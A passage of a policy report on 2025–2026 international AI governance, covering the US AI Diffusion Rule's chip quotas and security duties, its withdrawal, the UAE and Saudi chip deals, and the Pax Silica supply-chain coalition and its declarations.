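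The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. American negotiators can build on the wording of the Chapel Hill text, but the G20 cannot force any member to follow it.

### Replies from people who want common rules

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, disputed the contrast between a free American market and a regulated European one, arguing that the United States often ends up with similar safeguards through court cases and state laws. In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), she said the EU was working on its own plan for testing models before release and discussing the subject with its G7 partners.

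American practice partly supports her view. The administration had set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model and said that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

Guterres and Altman have both called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues, who are academic supporters of cooperation, considered that premature. They think AI changes too quickly for one institution, and that overlapping networks can keep working when one part fails. They compare this to the internet, which has technical standards but no central government.

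So they partly agree with Kratsios about central control, but they disagree with him about whether national rules are enough. They argue that the harms cross borders, so governments need compatible ways to identify and reduce them, and that a company selling worldwide benefits from this too. Their argument is stronger than his for dangers such as cyberattacks, where a model released in one country can cause damage in another. It is weaker for questions like copyright or the use of AI in schools, which countries can settle differently without much harm to their neighbours.

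The United States has accepted some common approaches. In June 2026 the G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, which covers AI chatbots and favours compatible rules among advanced economies. That same month, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement backing a pro-growth approach to AI.

### Which texts led to anything

| Text | US position | What followed |
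|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Three more summits and an international scientific report |
| Military AI declaration, 2023 | Led it | A plenary, plans for three working groups, and expert exchanges; current activity unclear |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Led it | No project of its own |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | No clear change in any government's policy |
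| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Voluntary platforms, with no visible effect on safety so far |
| G20 principles, September 2026 | Hosted the talks | Too early to judge |

The Bletchley declaration has the best record because governments gave specific people follow-up work. Britain commissioned a report, and another country agreed to host a further summit. The United States and Britain also launched their testing institutes at the summit, though the declaration did not require them to. The record is still mixed, because by the Paris summit the meetings had moved away from the dangers that prompted them.

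The scientific work has lasted better. Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July 2026 saw growing agreement about the risks, partly because of the two reports. Both reports found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing their systems, but governments have not agreed on what to do about them.

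## The AI Diffusion Rule and the chip deals that replaced it

The summit declarations required very little of governments and gave them very little in return. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration offered something more valuable, access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how many of these chips most countries could buy and set out what buyers could do to get more.

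Under the AI Diffusion Rule, countries and companies that accepted American security conditions could buy more chips. No other government signed the rule, so it worked like a standing offer rather than an agreement. It was the clearest attempt in these eight cases to exchange compute for security promises.

The administration had two aims that were hard to combine. According to *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet for the rule, it wanted to stop critical technology from moving offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails", which meant selling many chips abroad.

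### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different terms for three groups of countries. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of these places, with no parent outside them, could import chips without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the largest models.

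Under the rule, BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and for their companies wherever those companies operated.

All other countries were in the middle, including India, Singapore, the UAE, Israel and Switzerland. So were 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. BIS would normally approve licences for these countries until each reached a fixed quota, and would then refuse any more licences.

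### What 790 million units would buy

The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The quota therefore equaled about 49,900 H100s.

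That quota covered all of 2025 to 2027, and chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. Because TPP measures speed, newer, faster chips would use up the quota sooner. A country buying chips twice as fast as the H100 could have bought only about 25,000.

Every middle country had the same quota, so India could import no more than Malta. But there were several ways to get chips outside the quota or to raise it:

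| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | Any one buyer outside the embargoed group | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | All buyers in a middle country together | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | The same buyers | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated operator | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
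| Universal validated operator | An approved company from the United States or a partner country | 7% of the company's AI compute in any one middle country and 25% outside the partner group | Depends on the company's size |

The limits for national operators are equivalent to almost exactly 40,000 H100s, then 60,000, 80,000 and so on, which suggests that BIS set them in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

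The last two routes mattered most. A validated operator was a data-centre company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance, so it did not need a licence for each shipment. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that chips for these companies would not count against a country's quota.

An American cloud company with chips equivalent to a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India as a universal operator, provided it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States. That is more than India's entire quota of 49,900, which would still have been fully available to Indian buyers. An Indian company could have installed up to 320,000 H100s in India by 2027 as a national operator, but only if India had made an arrangement with Washington.

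The quota was therefore a firm limit only for companies that could not or would not meet the security conditions. The rule still favoured American companies, which could use one approval in many countries. A company from a middle country needed a separate approval for each country and had to give BIS a list of its customers. It could lose its status if either government cancelled the arrangement between them.

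### What operators had to do

The security duties for validated operators were detailed and strict. An operator had to:

- meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and have an accredited assessor confirm this every year
- have no windows in the main server areas, and either patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes
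- store the weights of the largest models on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast anyone could extract data from them
- investigate staff for ties to embargoed countries and run a programme to detect insider threats
- stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers
- report the number and location of its chips twice a year and let US officials inspect its records and sites

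National operators also had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the approved country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between a data centre and secure servers nearby. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 300 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

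These conditions would have made theft and smuggling harder, but they dealt much less with AI safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and misuse. Operators could not use the chips for human rights abuses, but they did not have to test a model for dangerous abilities before running it. A country could get its full quota without adopting the Bletchley Declaration or asking its companies to sign the Seoul commitments.

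Operators also needed permission to train the largest controlled models outside the partner countries. They could run finished models there, and could adapt a controlled model if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used in its original training. A middle country could therefore host a great deal of AI, but its most capable systems would have to be trained elsewhere.

### A control on model weights

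BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An exemption let developers send these weights to companies from the partner countries, but BIS would normally refuse a licence to send them to anyone else.

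The threshold could rise because BIS exempted any model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best openly published model. Restricting the export of a capability that anyone could download would have achieved little. If an open model caught up with the closed ones, many closed models would no longer need a licence.

BIS applied the control to foreign models as well. If a French company trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, US law would cover the weights because the chips were subject to US export rules.

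The control worked only against developers that already wanted to keep their models secret, because a developer could still publish its weights. OpenAI would have needed a licence to store a closed model in an Indian company's well-guarded data centre, but not to post the same model on the internet, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download it. BIS probably had to accept this gap, since restricting publication would have raised free-speech objections and hurt American open-source developers.

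### Chip makers and second-tier countries object

The chip industry attacked the rule at once. MeriTalk reported that executives warned it would derail AI progress and stifle American innovation. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, since it covered technology that was already widely available. The docket had received 67 public comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

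Foreign governments minded the ranking as much as the number of chips. Two European commissioners said they were concerned about limits on some EU members, since the rule put countries in the EU's single market in different groups. India had the same quota as Malta, though its population is about 3,000 times Malta's. Singapore ranked below Ireland, which is militarily neutral, even though Singapore has long been a close security partner of the United States. The UAE was planning data centres far larger than the quota allowed.

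The Biden administration replied that the rule made buying chips simpler and more predictable. Small buyers would need no licence, and large ones could plan three years ahead. Nvidia's warning about lost sales was weak in the short term, because buyers had few other suppliers.

The rule's defenders were right that the quota was less restrictive than it looked, but they had a weaker answer to the complaint about how the rule ranked countries. Signing US-backed declarations on AI safety, as India did at Bletchley and Singapore did in Seoul, did not improve a country's chip allocation. To get better access, its government would have had to negotiate new assurances or let American cloud companies build its data centres.

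### Withdrawn by press release

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the withdrawal followed protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

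The main duties never took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have given assurances or how many operators would have met the standards. BIS had set up a public dashboard to show how much of each quota buyers had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

The press release left exporters unsure what the law was, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee that she would advise clients to comply with the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

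Confusion over whether the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect lasted for 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that it was. One version of the Commerce Department's press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while another said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

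Older controls remained in force throughout. BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that they still needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, as Mondaq reported.

BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. The government evidently did not need that control to restrict models, since it had cut off foreign access to two American models that June. Morrison Foerster points out that two provisions survived. One is an exemption for manufacturing chips. The other extends the chip provision of the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. The United States therefore kept the Diffusion Rule's wider legal reach, though it had dropped the rule's general offer of chips.

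### A replacement that never appeared

Commerce promised a new rule in May 2025. In late February 2026, a draft reached the White House office that reviews regulations, but its entry later disappeared from the public tracking system without explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft as tying chip exports to investment by foreign companies. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never got past an early stage.

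The Biden administration had mainly asked chip buyers to meet security conditions. The draft would also have required them to invest. The Trump administration never imposed such a general rule, but investment has featured prominently in its separate deals.

### The deal with the UAE

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. Each year's imports would be ten times the Diffusion Rule's quota, and the chips would be faster.

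The licences that followed were much smaller. Microsoft said it received permission in September 2025 to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, if it met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so counting each as two H100s gives a low estimate for the G42 approval of 1.1 billion units of TPP, about 40% more than the old quota for the whole country.

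On 10 July 2026 BIS went further and dropped the licence requirement for selected buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

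BIS set no limit on the number of chips. Other companies in the UAE still need licences, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes, but they can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

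Unusually, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the two companies will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company requires. If it means moving the headquarters or ownership to the United States, American officials and courts would gain much more direct control over G42 than a security promise could give them.

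### Security in the UAE agreement

BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's export controls. BIS has an export control officer there and described the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. It also cited the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Most middle countries could copy the Emirati export controls, but very few could match the investment.

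The July rule has no equivalent to the Diffusion Rule's list of duties for data centres, which included meeting FedRAMP High, yearly assessments and twice-yearly chip counts. Individual approvals and the agreement between the two governments may include similar conditions, and Commerce did attach security requirements to the 2025 approvals. Outsiders can't tell from the published rule how strict those conditions are or whether anyone checks them.

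Critics fear that the chips will end up serving China if G42 rents its computing power to Beijing, according to an Italian newspaper analysis, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that some of the commentary was inaccurate and that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that gained the most from the decision, so his assurance is weak evidence by itself.

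G42's earlier conduct provides better evidence. In December 2023, its chief executive said that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. This meant giving up established suppliers, and it came before the 2025 deals. Access to American chips can evidently lead to real changes in behaviour, at least in a company that wants a lot of them.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has since closed part of the gap. It requires a licence when a data centre rents more than 12 million units of TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies from embargoed countries. When BIS gave G42 its licence-free status, it made clear that this did not override controls on particular uses and users. The remote-access rule is one of those controls, so G42 would need a licence if it knowingly used new chips to rent that much computing power to Chinese customers.

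### Saudi Arabia's smaller opening

Saudi Arabia's main chip buyer is Humain, a state-owned AI company that the kingdom launched in May 2025. Nvidia announced that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s and planned to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. In November 2025 Commerce gave Humain the same approval as G42, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

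The July 2026 rule then gave a new status to the UAE but not to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia was in a group of countries that BIS restricts over missile technology concerns, and BIS still enforces licence requirements for chips going there. Investment and a state visit were enough to win Saudi Arabia a large licence but not a standing exemption, so a company like Humain must rely on individual approvals.

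It is unclear how many of the promised chips had reached either country by late 2026. An approval only sets the maximum a company may buy, and the company still needs money, electricity and a finished building. In October Ruth Berry of Nvidia said that the company's plans in the region "have not changed" despite the conflict with Iran (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A month later, Hancock (2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*) described how trouble at Nvidia threatened to complicate both countries' plans. Because the Gulf states rely on one supplier, they are exposed to its problems as well as to decisions in Washington.

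### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also has a programme open to many more countries. In an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), Trump told the government to promote "full-stack" packages that combine chips and data-centre equipment with models, security measures and applications. The aim was for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and "governance models".

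Consortia of companies sell the packages, and the government chooses the consortia and supports their sales abroad. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) followed in October, and the department asked companies for proposals in April 2026, nine months after the order. According to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, US officials would present the packages that the department selected.

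The programme does not guarantee any country a set number of chips. Security comes partly from American suppliers, who can install and maintain protections as part of the package, and partly from ordinary export law, which still applies. This could suit a country with few engineers better than the Diffusion Rule's long list of duties. It would also make that country more dependent on its suppliers, since replacing one part of a combined system is difficult.

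It is unclear whether any package has led to chips reaching a foreign data centre. Proposals were invited only in April 2026, so large deliveries by the end of the year would have been surprising.

### Five countries need licences again

Middle-tier countries without a chip deal benefited for a year and a half after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil generally needed no licence for advanced chips unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. They could buy more than the rule's quota and had no new security duties.

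This ended in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that the remote-access rule singled out. The rule exempts US-headquartered companies there, so American cloud companies again have an easier route than local ones, as they did under the Diffusion Rule.

The rule also applies to data centres that already rent significant computing power to companies from embargoed countries. They have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these arrangements contestable. Linked data centres that work as one count together towards the limit, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings.

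The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule but wrote it with other agencies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the bureau, attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect at once, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. A government trying to anticipate American chip policy would have had to follow several agencies.

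### General rules and separate deals

On paper, the Diffusion Rule was far more predictable than the deals. A company in Portugal could look up how many chips its country could import, what a validated operator had to do, and how the limit would rise each quarter until 2027. Nothing equivalent exists for the Gulf deals, so a government that reads the UAE's terms still can't work out what it would have to offer for the same treatment.

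In practice, the published schedule lasted four months. The UAE framework has been in place for a year and a half, and its terms have improved. However, it has existed under only one president, while the Diffusion Rule passed to a new administration a week after its announcement. The UAE's broader partnership with the United States has already survived a change of government. Biden named the country a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and Trump built on this.

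Verification is the Diffusion Rule's strongest point. Its duties were public, and outside assessors would have checked many of them. Every validated operator would have reported its chips in the same way, so BIS could have compared operators and spotted missing hardware, though it may not have had enough staff to inspect data centres around the world. A separate deal needs fewer inspectors and allows stricter conditions on one risky buyer, but the public has to trust both governments that those conditions exist and that someone enforces them.

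Either arrangement is easy to reverse legally. The commerce secretary can remove a company from the UAE list without first asking for public comment, which is also how Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The UAE deal is harder to reverse politically. Going back on it would anger a military partner and major investor, as well as eight American companies that can now import chips there freely. The countries that would have gained from the Diffusion Rule's predictability had no single agreement to defend, and many of them disliked the rule.

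Each delivery also makes the UAE's position more secure, because refusing licences does not affect chips that have already arrived. American leverage is therefore greatest while the campus is still short of chips. If G42 is not a US company by 6 April 2027, officials will have to decide whether to enforce the deadline they set against a buyer they have courted for two years.

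## Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition

The Gulf chip deals each cover one country's buyers. Since December 2025, the State Department has been building Pax Silica, a coalition of governments from along the AI supply chain, from mines to data centres. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral that silicon comes from. According to Startmag, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, who leads the coalition, told the *Financial Times* that the world had no group of governments specifically for managing the AI economy and that the G7 and G20 were unsuited to the job.

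Governments have signed three texts under the Pax Silica name. The founding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, a statement on AI regulation had 35, and a declaration on protecting technology and infrastructure had ten in November.

### What the founders promised

Seven governments signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 12 December 2025. In about 500 words, they set out what they hoped to do together:

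- encourage partnerships on energy, on refining and processing minerals, and on chips, compute and advanced manufacturing
- build "trusted" networks, cables and data centres
- reduce "excessive dependencies" and respond to dumping and overcapacity, which means foreign producers flooding a market with cheap goods
- cooperate on enforcing their own policies to keep sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control"
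- try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology

The concern about dumping follows from the aim of reducing dependence. If one country refines most of a mineral, its government can cut off supply to other countries, so they want a refinery elsewhere. A new refinery usually has higher costs, so the dominant producer can lower its prices until the newcomer fails, unless several governments agree to keep buying from the newcomer or to tax the cheaper imports.

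The signatories did not name China, although these passages are obviously about it. They also set no dates, sums or quotas. They promised to cooperate only on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules.

The last promise matters most to a country short of compute, but it is one of the weakest. The signatories will "endeavor" to provide access, but they did not define "trusted partner" or say how many chips such a partner could expect, whereas under the Diffusion Rule a country could look up its quota.

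### Signatories and guests

Sources disagree about how many members Pax Silica has, partly because some count governments that only attended its first meeting. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), an event page from an American think tank, says Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed with the United States. Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists Israel among the countries that attended without signing. MeriTalk listed Israel as an existing signatory a month later, so seven members, including the United States, is probably right.

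The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the launch but did not sign, while Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD sent observers. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, nonetheless includes the Netherlands and the UAE in the founding alliance. The Atlantic Council gives eleven signatories for the same month.

Later counts are easier to reconcile:

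| Date | Signatories | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | Launch |
| 12 January 2026 | 8 | Qatar joined |
| Spring 2026 | 12 | Sweden joined, after the UAE, India and Greece |
| May 2026 | 15 | Norway joined, after Finland and the Philippines |
| August 2026 | 25 | Ten more had joined around the June summit |

The trade publication GovCon Exec called Norway the 15th signatory but named only 14. It left out Greece, which it had listed when Sweden joined a few weeks earlier.

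Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that joined in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten countries from the State Department's list. Ten fits better with the total of 25 that ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, gives for August. The European Commission also signed for the EU as a whole (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

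India signed on to Pax Silica on the last day of the New Delhi AI summit in February. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had not expected it to join so soon. Some had worried that India had missed its chance to shape the group by staying out in December. The American delegation left New Delhi with a summit declaration that barely mentioned risk and with India's signature on Pax Silica.

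Taiwan makes the chips behind almost all notable AI models, but in May it was still not listed as a member of Pax Silica. A supply-chain coalition can work with TSMC through the company's American customers, but Taiwan's absence is odd for a group meant to cover the whole chain.

### The June statement on AI regulation

At a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, the State Department presented a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. A government could sign it without joining Pax Silica, and 35 did, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington.

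The United States was promoting this pro-growth statement while it argued against new AI bodies at the UN and the G20. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and want companies to be able to test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and investment in data centres. They will explore exporting AI technology together, an arrangement similar to the American AI Exports Program but with more sellers.

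MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Washington would like governments to read it that way, but the signatories did not promise to repeal or avoid any particular law. A government with strict AI rules could sign and argue that its rules encourage investment by making people trust the technology.

The signatories also endorsed wider access to AI compute at a time when a US order was blocking foreign users from two leading American models.

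Startmag reported that Helberg contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" he associates with the UN's Global Digital Compact. He thinks the UN approach risks "synchronized mediocrity". Pax Silica began with minerals and factories, but six months later it was also a way to gather support for the American position on regulation.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) relays the State Department's account of the text, which describes two kinds of assets the signatories want to protect.

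Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer to a hostile party could give that party a large military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or threaten national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms.

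These definitions cover far more than AI chips. A lithography machine clearly qualifies as sensitive technology, and a common industrial chemical might too if one country supplied most of it, because a hostile owner could use it as economic leverage. This breadth suits a coalition whose members supply very different things, but it would be a serious problem if governments later used the same definitions to decide which exports to ban.

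The Pax Silica declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China.

The governments instead proposed five working groups. They would deal with:

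- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for trade and production
- the security and resilience of AI technology

Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, the machines that make the chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. He thinks the declaration matters because governments accepted shared responsibility for protecting all three. Whether they have really accepted it will depend on the working groups, because governments can agree that a port is important without spending anything on it.

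The declaration's official text refers to "Super Intelligence" rather than AI. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) explains that Trump's executive order of 29 September gives the two terms the same meaning. The declaration is therefore about ordinary AI supply chains, not machines smarter than people. Bello objects that if governments call every system superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which a more capable system needs closer checks.

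European governments disliked the term too. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries also worried about vague definitions and about keeping their freedom to regulate. None of the ten signatories belongs to the EU. The *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week, but on 25 November Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still listed only the United States and nine partners as signatories.

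The least demanding statement drew the most signatures, and the one that might eventually lead to joint controls drew the fewest. The gap may narrow, since the November declaration is only weeks old.

### A fund without confirmed money

On 26 March 2026, the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund. The fund would support critical minerals, manufacturing and infrastructure for chip supply chains, and the department hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would also contribute.

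Before such an announcement pays for a refinery, Congress must make the money available, the department must commit it to a recipient, and the recipient must be paid. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million had passed any of these stages. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but it made the request in explanatory material rather than an enacted law.

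| Plan | What the United States announced | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | An intention to allocate $250 million | No confirmed appropriation or spending |
| Cargo tracking, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million | Applications closed; no confirmed award or start of work |
| Philippine industrial site | A large hub with AI data centres | Still a proposal, with mass protests |
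| Sovereign-wealth investment | Hoped-for contributions to the fund | No confirmed contribution |

The sovereign-wealth plan depends heavily on the Gulf members. The Emirati investment company MGX sent people to the June summit, but that does not commit it to anything. The UAE has promised to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States, about 4,000 times the size of the intended fund, so a government looking for capital might do better to talk to Abu Dhabi directly.

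### Tracking cargo through Panama

The cargo project is further along than the fund. At the June summit, US officials announced $50 million in foreign aid and a platform called Pax Pass to speed up shipments of valuable AI goods, the news agency IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). They also announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University.

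On 12 August the State Department invited bids for a related system, the Silicon Highway, which would begin in Panama. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify them. AI would then estimate the risk of each shipment. If a manifest listed AI servers and the customs declaration listed ordinary computers, for example, officers could open the container. Cargo from approved shippers would get through faster.

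Bidders had eight days to apply. The public listing allowed up to three awards of as much as $50 million each, but gave total funding as $0. The State Department told applicants that its figure of up to $50 million covered both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. Bureaucracy Times points out that the $0 entry does not prove the money was missing. By 17 November the outlet had been unable to confirm that anyone had won an award or started work.

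Better cargo data could help curb chip smuggling, but a pilot in Panama would do little to prevent diversion in the Southeast Asian countries where US officials see the greatest risk. The department would also have to decide who can see the shipping data and how companies can appeal if the system wrongly marks them as risky. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law.

### Protests in the Philippines

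The proposed Philippine hub would cover about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*), or roughly 16 square kilometres if these are American football fields. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against the plan when the ten governments signed in San Francisco, and protesters had gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August.

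The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that Pax Silica could change regional security arrangements as well as trade. This makes the hub a bigger commitment for Manila than an ordinary industrial park, since it would tie part of the Philippine economy to one side of the US-China rivalry. The Philippines belongs to Pax Silica but was not among the ten signatories in November. Its government could still welcome the hub, but it would have to persuade voters first.

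### Security without safety

The three texts contain very little about the dangers that the Bletchley Declaration described:

| Text | Testing models | Accidents | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration | Nothing | Nothing | Keeping sensitive technology from undue access or control |
| June 2026 statement | Support for rules that let companies test and deploy AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| San Francisco Declaration, as the State Department summarised it | Nothing | Disruption of infrastructure, but nothing about AI models going wrong | Theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile parties |

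*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the November text as an effort to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Misuse here mainly means use by a hostile party that acquires the technology. It does not include a criminal using a lawfully sold chatbot to plan a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

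The founders called "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, and the phrase could refer to safe AI. Elsewhere in the declaration, though, they apply "trusted" to partners, vendors and networks. For a supply-chain official, that usually means knowing who owns a supplier and which government could put pressure on it, so a trusted vendor can still sell a dangerous model.

Pax Silica is therefore an AI security arrangement, not an AI safety one. It could still help safety indirectly, because governments that can track chips could more easily enforce a future limit on training dangerous models. No such limit exists, and the June signatories said they favour rules that encourage growth.

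Governments can work on both AI safety and supply chains while keeping the two separate. Six of the seven founders of Pax Silica, all but Israel, also belong to the network of AI testing institutes. On 10 November, five days before the San Francisco signing, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The declaration, which is separate from the summit statement of February 2025, says that the risks of frontier models are global and that no state or company can manage them all alone.

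American spending plans show the change in priorities more clearly. The State Department wants $250 million for Pax Silica, which is 25 times the yearly budget of the government's own AI testing centre and about 22 times what governments and foundations pledged when the testing network began. But the American share of those pledges depended on an aid agency that soon closed, and the Pax Silica Fund would also come from foreign aid.

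### Who gains from the coalition

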